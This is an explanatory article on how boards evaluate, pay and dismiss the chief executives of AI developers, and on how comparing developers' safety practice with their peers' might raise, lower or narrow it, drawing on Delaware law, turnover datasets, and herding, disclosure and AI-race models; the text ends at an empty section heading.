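# How boards discipline the heads of AI companies, and whether comparing safety practice changes it

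## What a board can do to a chief executive, and what benchmarking means

A board of directors holds final legal authority over a company. It hires the chief executive to run the company from day to day, sets their pay and can fire them. At an AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, the chief executive also decides safety practice: how long to test a model, what safeguards to build, how well to secure the model against theft, what to monitor, which incidents to report and when to delay a release. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards, leaves the final decision on release to the chief executive or a delegate. However, a safety committee of the non-profit that controls OpenAI can halt a release.

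A chief executive who does much more than rivals about safety gives up time and revenue, while one who does much less takes risks that fall partly on the company and partly on everybody else. Do boards punish either? How does safety practice across the industry change when boards, investors and raters start comparing developers?

### Who elects the directors

Most of the relevant law comes from Delaware, where OpenAI, Anthropic and a large share of other big American companies are incorporated. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter places a company's business under the direction of its board, unless the company's charter (its "certificate of incorporation") provides otherwise. The bylaws or the board set the terms on which officers, including the chief executive, hold office. By default, a majority of the directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides.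 On a board of seven, four directors can therefore hold a valid meeting and three of them can dismiss the chief executive, unless the charter or bylaws set a stricter rule.

Shareholders normally elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the votes can remove them with or without cause. If directors serve staggered terms, shareholders need cause to remove them unless the charter says otherwise. A charter can also let one class of shares elect particular directors, or give some directors more votes than others. AI developers have used this freedom heavily. A trust appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors, and a non-profit foundation appoints all of OpenAI's.

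Directors cannot remove one another. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* cites a 2010 ruling, *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, that reaffirmed this. Chief executives usually sit on the board, so a board can fire its chief executive and still have that person as a director until they resign or the shareholders vote them off.

### What directors owe, and to whom

In an ordinary Delaware company, the directors must seek to maximise long-term value for the stockholders. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) quotes a court ruling under which other people's interests count "only instrumentally". Directors can still approve expensive safety practices so long as they believe stockholders will eventually benefit, for instance because the practices avert an accident that would destroy the company. Courts rarely second-guess such beliefs.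 Under the "business judgment rule", directors who act in good faith and with reasonable care escape liability even when the decision turns out badly.

Directors also owe a duty to monitor serious risks. *A Director's Duty of Oversight after Marchand in "Caremark" Case* (Markel, Morduchowitz and Catalano, 2022) traces this duty to *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware decision which held that a board must assure itself that important information will reach it in time. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors breach the duty if they have no reporting system at all, or if they have one and consciously neglect to watch it. The best-known application is *Marchand* (2019), in which shareholders sued after the ice cream maker Blue Bell sold products contaminated with listeria and customers died. The court held that food safety was "mission critical" for Blue Bell and let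 the suit go ahead because the complaint plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring it.

Serious harm from a model is an obvious candidate for the "mission critical" label at an AI developer, but the analogy is of limited help because the legal test is so demanding. In August 2026, *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) dismissed a suit against the aircraft maker's directors over a door plug that blew off in flight. The opinion restates that shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that directors knew they were neglecting their duties, and that even gross negligence is not enough. It also distinguishes legal risk from business risk. Directors have no discretion to let a company break the law, but they can decide how much effort to spend on preventing outsiders' crimes against the company when no statute sets a level.

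Where no law sets how much testing or security an AI model needs, a developer's board that reads its safety reports and then accepts weak safety practices is very hard to sue. The duty to monitor pushes boards to obtain safety information, but it does not set a level of safety practice, least of all one relative to rivals.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the board of such a company to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Delaware created the form in 2013, but Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the first written ruling on these directors' duties came only on 29 July 2026,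 in *Drakes Landing*. The company in that case was short of cash and had accepted financing that would raise two investors' combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Directors of an ordinary company who sell control must seek the best price for stockholders. The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation do not have that single goal, and it dismissed the claims.

The ruling rested on a safe harbour in the statute, under which a balancing decision satisfies the directors' duties if they were informed and disinterested and the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares (or, in a listed company, $2 million of stock if that is less) can sue over the balancing duty. Members of the public have no claim under it. The company must report to its stockholders at least every two years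 on its progress towards the public benefit, but the board chooses the standards for measuring that progress, and the statute does not require the company to publish the report or use an outside standard.

A public benefit corporation's board can keep a chief executive who spends far more on safety than rivals do, without having to argue that shareholders will gain. It has much the same protection if it puts shareholders' returns ahead of safety.

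### From evaluation to dismissal

A board can discipline a chief executive in several steps, any of which it can skip, and dismissal is the last. The routine step is the annual evaluation, in which directors compare the year's results with goals they set earlier. What the chief executive worries about depends a good deal on whether those goals mention safety and whether they refer to rivals.

Directors need a chance to talk without the chief executive they are judging. Kelley Drye's *Checklist of Routine Annual Activities To Be Completed By NYSE-Listed Companies* includes regular sessions for directors who are not managers. It also lists the re-election of officers with one-year terms, which gives some boards a chance to let an appointment lapse quietly. According to Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook*, the requirement for separate sessions applies even to a controlled company, which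 is a listed company where one holder or group has more than half the votes for electing directors. The stock exchange's rules do not apply to privately held developers.

A dissatisfied board can cut a chief executive's pay, usually by shrinking the bonus or withholding shares. US securities rules also require listed companies to recover incentive pay that was based on accounts they later had to correct, a "clawback" that Skadden's *Compensation Committee Handbook* (2024) discusses. A safety failure alone does not trigger this rule, so any financial penalty for poor safety practice depends on the board's choice or the executive's contract.

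If the facts are in dispute, the board can ask a committee of independent directors to investigate, and the committee typically hires outside lawyers. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on experts they chose with reasonable care, so an inquiry gives the board both findings and a record it can use to defend its decision.

A negotiated resignation often follows. *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018* (Gentry, Harrison and colleagues, 2021) recounts the case of Ray Irani, who had led Occidental Petroleum for 20 years when large investors pressed for change in 2010. That October the board announced that he would step down, but he kept the job until the following May and then became executive chairman. None of these formal steps looks like a firing, and both sides had reasons to avoid the appearance of one. An executive with long tenure and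 a large shareholding can bargain, the company wants a smooth handover and an enforceable non-compete clause, and the departing executive wants to save face.

Outright dismissal does happen, as when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, only for him to return four days later.

### What counts as forced turnover

Forced turnover means a chief executive's departure that the board brought about, whether the company announced it as a dismissal or a resignation. The definition is hard to apply because outsiders see the announcement but seldom the conversation before it.

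Gentry and colleagues tried to classify chief executive departures more reliably. They gathered press reports and company filings on 4,141 departures at large and mid-sized US listed companies and some smaller ones, and sorted each into one of eight categories. The coders treated a departure as voluntary unless they found enough evidence that it wasn't. They counted 870 dismissals for job performance and 153 for misconduct or breaches of policy, together about a quarter of the total. Retirements were the largest group, at 2,193. An independent coder recoded 200 of the cases and reached the same result in 87% of them.

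They then compared their list with three datasets from earlier published studies. The correlations between the four ranged from 0.43 to 0.62, where 1 means that two lists always agree and 0 means that they are unrelated. Any two lists disagreed on 10% to 25% of the departures they shared. That is more disagreement than one would like between studies of the same kind of event, mostly at the same kind of company.

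Some of the differences between the datasets were errors, and others came from rules of thumb. Earlier researchers often treated a departure as voluntary if the executive stayed on the board or was over 64. Irani was 75 and still chairman, so he met both criteria, and one dataset recorded his exit as voluntary. Another did the same for Donald Peterson of Avaya, a telecoms company. He gave up the chief executive's job in July 2006, as quarterly profit fell to $44 million from $194 million a year earlier, but stayed on as chairman for two months. The datasets also differed on whether removal for misconduct counts.

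The choice of dataset affects results. In three of the four datasets, dismissal had a similar, weak correlation with downgrades by stock analysts, but the fourth did not show this pattern. Findings about dismissal that rely on a single coding scheme are therefore somewhat suspect.

In *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover*, Jenter and Lewellen use the rate at which chief executives leave companies with very good results as a baseline, rather than classifying each departure individually. They attribute any excess at other companies to worse performance. Suppose, for example, that 6% leave each year where results are excellent and 10% leave where results are mediocre. The 4-point difference means that 40% of the departures at the mediocre companies would not have happened had results been good. Using this method, Jenter and Lewellen attribute close to half of all departures to performance, while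 earlier studies classed only 20% as forced. They attribute 41% of the departures that those studies called voluntary to performance as well.

Their estimate is a strong reason to think that counts of forced turnover are too low, but it cannot replace the narrower concept used here. The method requires many departures and deliberately ignores who initiated each one. It therefore cannot distinguish a chief executive who quits because the board wants weaker safeguards from one whom the board removes for having weak safeguards. The eight categories of Gentry and colleagues also do not include one for safety. A removal over safety practice would probably be classed under job performance or breaches of policy, depending on how the press reported it.

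### What benchmarking compares

A peer group is the set of companies with which a board, an investor or a rater compares a company. The peer norm is the usual level of a practice or expense in that group, such as its average or median. Benchmarking means comparing one company with that norm. (AI researchers also use "benchmark" for a test of what a model can do, which is a separate matter.)

Whether a company looks better or worse than its peers can depend on the norm chosen. Suppose four developers spend 2%, 3%, 4% and 11% of their budgets on safety. The company at 4% is below the average of 5% but above the median of 3.5%. Dropping the biggest spender from the peer group lowers the average to 3%, which puts the same company above average.

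Boards have more practice benchmarking financial results than anything else. Listed companies report these under common accounting rules, and researchers routinely subtract the industry average from a company's return, as Gentry and colleagues do. Judging an executive on what remains is called relative performance evaluation. It spares executives the blame for an industry-wide slump, but it doesn't protect a chief executive who alone delays a model, because the lost revenue lowers that company's results and not its peers'.

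Safety practice is harder to compare because testing, safeguards and security have no common unit of measurement, and much of the evidence comes from the developers themselves. Ellen Aprill, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, points out that outsiders struggle to judge the quality of a company's governance because the law requires companies to disclose so little about it.

Safety spending can be measured in money, but it only shows effort. A high figure may reflect thorough work, waste, or a model that needs more safeguards. A board could, without contradicting itself, praise its chief executive for safety practice above the peer norm and complain about spending above that norm, so evidence about one cannot replace evidence about the other.

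There are three rival predictions about how comparing developers affects their safety practice. Suppose five developers score 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 out of 10 for safety practice, an average of 5.

- **Comparison raises safety practice.** Boards punish chief executives who fall below the norm and leave the leaders alone. The two laggards climb to 5, and the average rises to 5.8.
- **Comparison lowers it.** Boards see practice above the norm as a cost that rivals avoid. The two leaders drop to 5, and the average falls to 4.2.
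- **Comparison only narrows the spread.** Standing out in either direction is dangerous for a chief executive. Scores bunch at, say, 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6, and the average stays at 5.

Even the last outcome would matter, because the weakest developer's safety practices would improve while the strongest developer's got worse. Whether that is better overall depends on which of the two is more likely to cause serious harm.

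Few companies train the most capable AI models, and they have rarely changed chief executives. That leaves too little data to estimate how boards respond when a company's safety practice is better or worse than the norm among its peers. The statistical evidence therefore has to come from industries with thousands of chief executive departures and long records of published comparisons, and how far each finding applies to AI developers has to be judged separately.

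## Economic models of dismissal and of comparison with peers

Economists usually model a board as a learner. It cannot see how able its chief executive is, so it starts from a guess, watches results and revises the guess. It dismisses the executive once a replacement looks better by more than the cost of the change. Hermalin and Weisbach (2017), in *Assessing Managerial Ability*, give a compact version in which "ability" means the profit a company can expect under that person. They set the ability of an average candidate at zero. The board sees one result, *s*, which is ability plus luck, and forms the estimate

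estimated ability = *s* × η / (τ + η)

where τ is the precision of the board's initial guess (one divided by its variance) and η is the precision of the result as a measure of ability. The board dismisses if the estimate falls below −*r*, where *r* is the cost of replacing the executive.

Suppose the board's initial guess is zero and is as precise as the result it observes. Its new estimate is then half the result. If replacing the CEO costs the equivalent of 5 percentage points of return, the estimate has to fall to −5% before dismissal is worthwhile, which takes a result of −10%. If results are noisier, so that the estimate is only a quarter of the result, dismissal takes a result of −20%. Noise therefore protects an incumbent, as does anything that makes replacement expensive, such as a founder whose staff would leave too.

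### Subtracting what happened to everybody

Relative performance evaluation is based on Bengt Holmström's more general informativeness principle from 1979. Under this principle, a measure belongs in an evaluation if it adds information about the executive's contribution beyond what existing measures provide. Rivals' results meet this test when the same shocks affect every company, because they show how large those shocks were.

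Jenter and Kanaan (2006), in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, apply this reasoning to dismissal. They write a company's result as the executive's ability, plus luck specific to the company, plus a shock common to the peer group. The board's best estimate of ability is then proportional to

own result − *b* × average result of peers

where *b* is the sensitivity of the company's result to its peers' results. Take a company that returns −20% in a year when its peers lose 15%, with the firing line at −10%. A board that looks at the raw figure dismisses. With a sensitivity of 1, the filtered figure is −5%, and the executive stays. If boards filter fully, forced turnover should be no more common in bad years for the industry than in good ones, which the next section tests.

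The filter works less well in a small peer group. In Jenter and Kanaan's model,

*b* = *C* / (*C* + *V*/(*n* − 1))

where *C* is the variance of the common shock, *V* is the variance of everything specific to one company, and *n* − 1 is the number of peers. If *C* and *V* are equal, a board with a hundred peers to look at should use a sensitivity of 0.99. With four peers it should use 0.8, and with two only 0.67, because the average of two companies is a poor guide to what hit everybody. The executive in the example then scores −8% with four peers and −10%, right on the line, with two. AI developers have few close peers, so even a perfectly rational board would leave some of the industry's bad luck on its chief executive's account.

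Comparison with peers has a worse problem when one company's conduct affects its rivals' results. Jenter and Kanaan give the example of an executive who starts a price war. Everyone's profits fall, and a board that subtracts the industry's losses excuses the person who caused them. A serious AI accident could work the same way. If one developer's model causes an accident and regulators respond by halting every developer's releases, the company responsible and its peers might each lose 20%, and subtracting the peers' loss would leave zero. No board would be quite so mechanical, but the subtraction is a fair way to judge executives only when they have no influence on their peers' results.

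### Why safety outcomes teach a board so little

Companies report financial results every quarter, but serious safety incidents are presumably rarer, so a record of safety outcomes is nearly useless for judging an executive.

Consider a constructed case with two kinds of chief executive. A careful one has a 4% chance of a serious incident each year and a careless one has an 8% chance. The board begins with even odds on which kind it has. Three years pass quietly. The chance of that is 0.96³, or 88.5%, under a careful executive and 0.92³, or 77.9%, under a careless one. Bayes' rule, in the two-type form that Hermalin and Weisbach set out, gives

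0.885 / (0.885 + 0.779) ≈ 53%

as the probability that the executive is careful. Three clean years have moved the board by three percentage points. It would take more than fifty to make it 90% sure.

A year with one incident is much stronger evidence than a quiet year. It raises the probability that the executive is careless to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.04), or 67%, and it would take about sixteen quiet years to bring that back to 50%. If boards dismissed executives on this evidence, one in three of those dismissed would be careful but unlucky.

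Dismissal would not reduce the risk much either. After the incident, the board expects a 6.7% chance of another in the coming year if it keeps the executive. A replacement from the same pool, who is as likely to be careful as not, would lower that to 6%. The board would have to run a search, disrupt the company and possibly lose many staff to remove two-thirds of a percentage point of annual risk. If learning were the only reason to dismiss, many boards ought to keep a chief executive after a first serious incident.

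The other reason to dismiss an executive is deterrence. A board might commit itself to firing whoever is in charge when something goes badly wrong, so that all its executives take care beforehand. Hermalin and Weisbach point out that deterrence models, like learning models, predict dismissals after bad results, and that it is hard to design a test that separates the two. The threat works only if it is credible, and the numbers above show why a board might not want to carry it out.

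A board that learns so little from outcomes will be inclined to judge the company's practice instead. It can find out every year how long the company tested a model, how many people work on security and whether the promised safeguards exist. The board also needs a way to tell whether, for example, six weeks of testing is a lot. The obvious way is to compare the company with its rivals, and sometimes this works well. If new models have become more dangerous and every other developer has doubled its testing, a board whose company has not done so has reason to suspect that the company tests too little. But if all the developers test too little because they are in a hurry, a company can match its rivals and still be unsafe.

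### Copying to protect a reputation

When boards and investors judge executives by comparing their choices with those of their peers, executives have a reason to copy each other. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who care about their reputations may imitate other managers' investments and ignore their own good information. This can be rational for the manager even though it is inefficient for society.

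In Scharfstein and Stein's model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest in similar projects. Each receives a private signal, good or bad, about whether the project will be profitable. Smart managers get informative signals and dumb ones get noise, but nobody, including the managers, knows who is smart. Outsiders see both decisions and the outcome, then judge who is smart. Scharfstein and Stein assumed that smart managers tend to get the same signal, so they tend to be wrong together. If the second manager contradicts the first, outsiders take the disagreement as a sign that at least one of them is dumb. If both invest and lose money, they may both be smart and have received the same misleading signal. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, summarizes the motive as "share the blame".

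Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, found that the assumption about being wrong together is unnecessary except in a knife-edge case. In a constructed example that follows their argument, everybody starts out believing that a project has a 60% chance of success. Success earns 10 and failure costs 20. Each manager's signal is right 65% of the time, independently of the other's. The first manager gets a good signal, which raises the odds enough to justify investing. The second gets a bad signal, which cancels the first and brings the chance of success back to 60%, where the project loses 2 on average. The owners would want to stay out, but the second manager invests, because success is still more likely than failure and the manager wants to look like somebody whose signal was right.

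If "investing" in this example stands for releasing a model without an extra safeguard, the second chief executive copies a rival's release even when their own tests suggest danger, but doesn't copy a rival's caution when their own tests look fine. When the rival holds back and the second developer's tests look fine, the signals cancel again, the belief returns to 60% safe, and the second chief executive releases. This asymmetry comes from the starting belief, and it reverses if people initially think the risk is more likely real than not. Under Scharfstein and Stein's original assumption, the second manager follows the first in either direction, so whoever moves first determines whether everybody adds the safeguard.

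The model's assumptions fit AI developers only in part. Releases are visible and happen in sequence, as the model requires, although much of the safety work behind them is not visible. In the model, outsiders eventually learn whether each decision was right. Because AI incidents are rare, that may take years, and until then outsiders must judge executives mostly by whether their decisions match those of other developers. This should strengthen the incentive to copy other developers. The assumption that executives care only about what the market thinks of their judgement is doubtful, because it describes a hired manager in mid-career much better than a founder with a large shareholding.

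*Peer effects in investment* (2023), a working paper on large and mid-sized US listed companies and some smaller ones, offers an indirect test of reputational herding. It reports that a company's investment follows its peers' more closely when the chief executive is new, and more closely still when that executive is less able or more heavily monitored. Reputational herding would produce this pattern. However, new executives also know less about their own companies, which gives them a reason to learn from others that is unrelated to reputation.

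If AI developers' safety practices grow more alike, that alone does not show that their boards punish deviation, because companies have further reasons to converge that do not involve punishment. Ottaviani and Sørensen contrast their subject with "statistical herding", in which investors who care only about profit still copy others because enough earlier decisions outweigh one person's private information. The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2016) describes another reason, from research by Frésard. Managers can learn whether a strategy works by watching rivals' share prices, and a company with an unusual strategy gives up that information. This incentive to imitate is strong before a company lists its own shares.

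### Why most executives keep to the standard

Herding models explain why a second mover copies the first. In *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation*, Zwiebel (1995) asked why managers stay with an industry standard when a strictly better innovation is available, meaning one at least as likely to reach any given level of performance.

When most companies follow the same standard, their results reveal the shock common to them all, so a board can accurately judge any other executive who follows the standard. The board has no such benchmark for an executive who does something different. Zwiebel adds a sharp drop in pay when performance is low, with dismissal as the natural example, and assumes that managers know more about their own ability than the market does.

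This example uses invented numbers to show who deviates from the standard. The board again sets the firing line at −10 for everyone. Under the standard, the measured result equals true performance plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. Under the innovation, true performance is 3 points better, but the error's standard deviation is 15 points.

| Executive's true performance on the standard | Chance of dismissal on the standard | Chance of dismissal with the innovation |
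|---|---|---|
| Weak (−15) | 84% | 55% |
| Average (0) | 2% | 19% |
| Outstanding (+25) | close to 0% | 0.6% |

The average executive has a strong reason not to innovate, because accurate measurement keeps the job safe and a better method raises the risk of losing it eightfold. The weak executive is likely to be dismissed anyway and benefits from less accurate measurement. The outstanding executive is far enough above the dismissal threshold to ignore it and can take the 3-point gain from the better method. In Zwiebel's general result, too, managers of very high and very low ability are the most likely to adopt superior innovations.

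A better method of testing or securing models could therefore go unused at most developers even if it cost nothing extra. The effect depends on the quality of the benchmark. With two or four peers, the board measures even conventional executives poorly, so they lose less by departing from standard practice than managers in an industry of a hundred companies would. Executives whom nobody can fire lose nothing by departing from it.

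The prediction about weak executives is also contested. *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009), a model of fund managers, has equilibria in which those with good reputations pay for their own research and those with poor reputations herd. In Zwiebel's model, by contrast, the weakest managers gamble. Theory alone will not settle whether the least careful AI developer would move towards its peers or away from them.

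A small model in *Assessing Managerial Ability* bears more directly on delay. In each of two periods, an executive can pick one of two projects or do nothing. One project earns 1 and the other loses 2. Able executives choose correctly more than two-thirds of the time. The rest can only guess, which loses 0.5 on average, so owners would prefer that they do nothing.

Hermalin and Weisbach find two stable outcomes. In one, everybody expects executives to hold back in the first period, so anyone who acts looks incompetent and nobody acts. In the other, everybody expects executives to act, so holding back suggests that an executive can't tell which project is good. Executives who can't tell therefore guess and act too. If half of executives are able and these choose correctly 80% of the time, companies lose an average of 0.05 each when every executive acts and nothing when none do. The owners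 would be better off if every executive held back, but no executive wants to be the only one to do so.

Two industries with identical companies and boards could thus differ in whether delay or haste looks like incompetence. Comparison with peers preserves whichever expectation formed first. Owners can break the pattern if they can write a contract that pays most for success, less for doing nothing and least for failure. For safety, that would require the board to recognise failure when it happens, and the rare-incident calculation suggests that it often could not.

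### What disclosure does to executives

Boards could make better comparisons if developers disclosed more. Hermalin and Weisbach worked out the other effects of greater disclosure in *Information Disclosure and Corporate Governance* (2008 draft; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012).

Hermalin and Weisbach start from the learning model, but let the owners choose how precise the reported information will be. Owners benefit from more precise reports because they can act on them, for instance by firing a poor executive whom they would otherwise have kept. But an executive whom the owners would keep if they received no news can only lose from news, and so will demand higher pay to work under closer scrutiny. A later version of the paper (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2010) suggests that disclosure reforms could explain part of the recent rise in both chief executives' pay and their turnover.

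Executives have more reason to exaggerate a report when owners give it more weight. Suppose an executive can raise a reported figure by 10 points. If owners give the report a weight of one-half, their estimate of the executive's ability rises by 5 points. If a reform makes reports three times as precise, the weight rises to three-quarters and the same exaggeration raises the estimate by 7.5 points, so the executive exaggerates more. Owners are not misled, because they expect the exaggeration and subtract it, but they would make the same subtraction for an executive who stopped exaggerating. The effort is wasted, and it can do harm if the executive raises this year's figures by lowering next year's.

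Punishing executives for distorting information helps only if the penalty is severe. A mild penalty leaves most of the exaggeration in place, and the company must also compensate the executive for the risk of being penalized. In one of Hermalin and Weisbach's examples, the pay an executive requires rises as controls tighten and falls only once they are strict enough.

Safety disclosures seem particularly open to this. A developer can run many easy tests if raters count published tests, or reclassify ordinary engineering as safety work if they compare spending. Yet trying to impress is not always wasteful. In Holmström's original model of career concerns, which Hermalin and Weisbach build on, the executive impresses the market by working harder, and the company gains. Likewise, a developer that hires more security staff to look good still has the extra staff. The benefit depends on whether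 the action that raises the published measure also lowers the risk.

It also matters whether a developer discloses results or choices. Hermalin and Weisbach compare an executive whose choice of project is public with one whose choice is secret. If the choice is public, a risk-averse executive prefers the riskiest project available, because the outcome of a project known to be a gamble is weak evidence about the person who ran it. If the choice is secret, the executive prefers the least risky project, other things being equal. Either arrangement can be better for the owners, depending on which projects are available.

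This looks like the opposite of Zwiebel's result, in which most managers want an accurate benchmark. The models differ in what executives know about their own ability. Hermalin and Weisbach's executive is as uncertain about it as everyone else and wants observers to learn as little as possible, whereas Zwiebel's average manager privately knows that they are good enough and wants observers to see it. Chief executives of AI developers presumably know much more than their boards about how careful they have been, which favours Zwiebel's model for safety practice, at least for executives who have been careful.

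In a summary of the paper, Hermalin and Weisbach (2011) acknowledge that they leave out what disclosure reveals to rivals and regulators. This is a large omission for AI developers, because rivals are among the most attentive readers of anything a developer publishes about its models. A later section covers tests of the disclosure model.

### Three companies and three kinds of penalty

None of these models directly says what happens to the average level of safety practice when companies face a penalty for departing from it. A constructed example can. Three companies would, left alone, spend 2%, 5% and 11% of their budgets on safety, an average of 6%. Each now weighs its own preference equally against the group average. Company *i*, with preference *p*ᵢ, chooses its spending *x*ᵢ to minimise

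(*x*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)² + (*x*ᵢ − *m*)²

taking the average *m* as given. The solution is the midpoint, *x*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ + *m*)/2. Since the choices themselves determine *m*, the companies adjust until everything is consistent.

If the penalty applies only to companies above the average, the second term disappears for those at or below it, and they spend what they prefer. The third company spends (11 + *m*)/2, so *m* = (2 + 5 + (11 + *m*)/2)/3, which gives *m* = 5. If the penalty applies only to companies below the average, the third company spends the 11 it prefers, and the first two spend (2 + *m*)/2 and (5 + *m*)/2. Then *m* = ((2 + *m*)/2 + (5 + *m*)/2 + 11)/3, which gives *m* = 7.25.

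| Penalty | First company | Second company | Third company | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 5% | 11% | 6% |
| For deviating either way | 4% | 5.5% | 8.5% | 6% |
| Only for exceeding the average | 2% | 5% | 8% | 5% |
| Only for falling short of it | 4.625% | 6.125% | 11% | 7.25% |

The two-sided penalty halves the spread and does not change the average, however heavily companies weigh the norm. The one-sided penalties move the average in the expected direction. The crucial question about real boards is therefore whether they treat deviations above and below the norm differently, and we cannot answer it with statistical work that measures only the distance from the norm.

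The two-sided penalty's effect on average spending depends on which norm boards use, even though the penalty appears neutral. If boards compare with the median instead of the average, the norm is the second company's 5%. The companies then spend 3.5%, 5% and 8%, and the average falls to 5.5%, because the big spender is further from the median than the small spender is.

When companies differ in size, the two-sided penalty can also greatly raise or lower the industry's total safety spending, even if the average percentage across companies stays the same. Suppose the company that prefers 2% has a budget ten times as large as each of the others. The penalty then raises total safety spending from 3% to 4.5% of the industry's combined budget. If the larger company is instead the one that prefers 11%, the total falls from 9.75% to about 7.9%.

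The example also treats each company's preference as fixed. That is hard to defend for AI developers, because how much a developer loses by being careful depends on how fast the others are moving.

### Races between developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) built the best-known model of this problem, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Several developers race to build a transformative AI system. Skipping safety work makes a developer faster, and the fastest wins. The probability of avoiding a disaster equals the winner's level of safety, and a disaster leaves every developer with nothing. Each developer has an incentive to cut safety a little to improve its chance of winning, which encourages the others to do the same.

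Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman solved the model for three cases, in which developers know no one's capability, know only their own, or know everyone's. They concluded that more knowledge makes disaster more likely. A hypothetical example with two developers shows why. Each has a capability that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. A developer's score is its capability minus its safety, and the higher score wins. Each developer cares only about winning without a disaster.

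If neither developer knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5. At that level, each has an even chance of winning, and cutting safety by one point improves that chance by about as much as it reduces the chance of surviving the win. If both developers know both capabilities, the weaker one will cut its safety to zero if necessary, because it gains nothing by losing. The stronger one can then win with a safety level equal to its lead in capability, but no higher. The average lead between two such developers is one-third, so the winner's average safety falls from 0.5 to 0.33.

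That average combines two opposite effects. In a quarter of cases the lead is above 0.5, and the leader feels less pressure to race and becomes safer than it would have been without knowing its lead. In the other three-quarters the race is close and safety drops. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager describe the same two effects in later work on information in AI races. Knowing rivals' capabilities reduces safety when those rivals prove to be close, which fairly describes developers that keep overtaking one another.

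The result is different in the same constructed case if developers learn about each other's safety practice instead. Suppose a developer knows nobody's capability but learns its rival's safety level. Its best response is to lower its own safety level from 0.5 to 0.33 if the rival has cut safety to zero, and to raise it to about 0.82 if the rival is fully safe. Developers therefore move towards each other's practice without any board telling them to.

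In practice, the two kinds of information are hard to separate. Under a safety framework, a developer that announces a new safeguard may also be announcing that its model has become more powerful, and rivals could respond to either piece of news.

Secrecy isn't clearly safer, either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two companies repeatedly choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold. In this model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the companies to sustain a safe pace. The result probably differs from that of the 2016 model because the developers there race only once, whereas companies that meet repeatedly can hold each other to an understanding, as long as each can see whether the other is keeping to it.

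Models also differ in who they assume a disaster would harm. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that unsafe developers advance faster and save the cost of precautions, but alone bear the risk of disaster. A board would then have a selfish reason to restrain its chief executive. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a disaster hits everyone, so a company that takes precautions shares the benefit with its rivals and the public. Actual risks are of both kinds. A stolen model or a lawsuit mainly hurts the developer responsible, while catastrophic misuse of its model would also hurt others.

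*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural evidence for the basic mechanism. Participants who lagged behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. They were playing a stylised game, without a director's legal duties or a company to lose. Still, the finding suggests that telling a developer it ranks behind on capability could make it less careful, regardless of where it ranks on safety.

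All these race models treat a developer as a single decision-maker, with no board. Adding a board to the constructed case shows how much dismissal policy could matter. The two developers cut safety so deeply because each saw losing a safe race as worth nothing, the same as a disaster. If a safe second place were worth half as much as winning, the weaker developer would have more to lose from a disaster and would pose less of a threat to the leader. The leader could then choose safety equal to twice its lead, up to the maximum of 1, and the winner's average safety would rise from 0.33 to 0.58. Many companies could do well in second place, but a chief executive whose board will dismiss them for coming second will race as though only winning counted.

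## Statistical studies: dismissal after poor performance

About one in nine large listed companies changes its chief executive each year. Korn Ferry's *2025 Global CEO Succession in Large- and Mid-Cap Companies* counted 411 changes at more than 3,600 companies in 2025, or 11%. The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* (2025) also gives 11% for the Russell 3000, an index of most large and mid-sized US listed companies and many small ones, and projects 13% for the 500 largest. In *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes* (2026), Russell Reynolds Associates, an executive search firm, described 2025 as another record year for departures. The firm counted 101 departures worldwide in the first half of 2026, down from 118 a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *Global CEO exits slump to nine-year low, insiders preferred* (2026).

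These counts do not separate forced turnover from retirement. *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025*, by the commercial research firm exechange, uses the firm's own scoring method and puts the forced share of Russell 3000 CEO departures at 39.8% in 2025. That is close to the record of 41.6% in 2024 and more than double the 18.7% of 2017. Multiplying the 2025 share by the Conference Board's 11% implies that boards force out about 4.4% of chief executives a year.

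Academic counts of dismissals are mostly lower and depend heavily on how dismissal is defined. *Robust Models of CEO Turnover* (Fee, Hadlock and colleagues, 2015) studied 6,787 changes of chief executive at US listed companies between 1991 and 2007. In an average year, 11.16% of companies changed chief executive, but press reports pointed to an ouster at 0.97%. Among the larger companies in the sample, the press reported ousters at 1.54% a year, while 4.81% made a severance or consulting payment to the departing executive, which Fee and colleagues take as a sign that the board wanted the change.

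The rate of forced turnover is therefore between 1% and 5% a year. Even at 4.4%, six AI developers would together dismiss about one chief executive every four years, so researchers would wait many decades for enough cases to analyse.

### How strongly results predict dismissal

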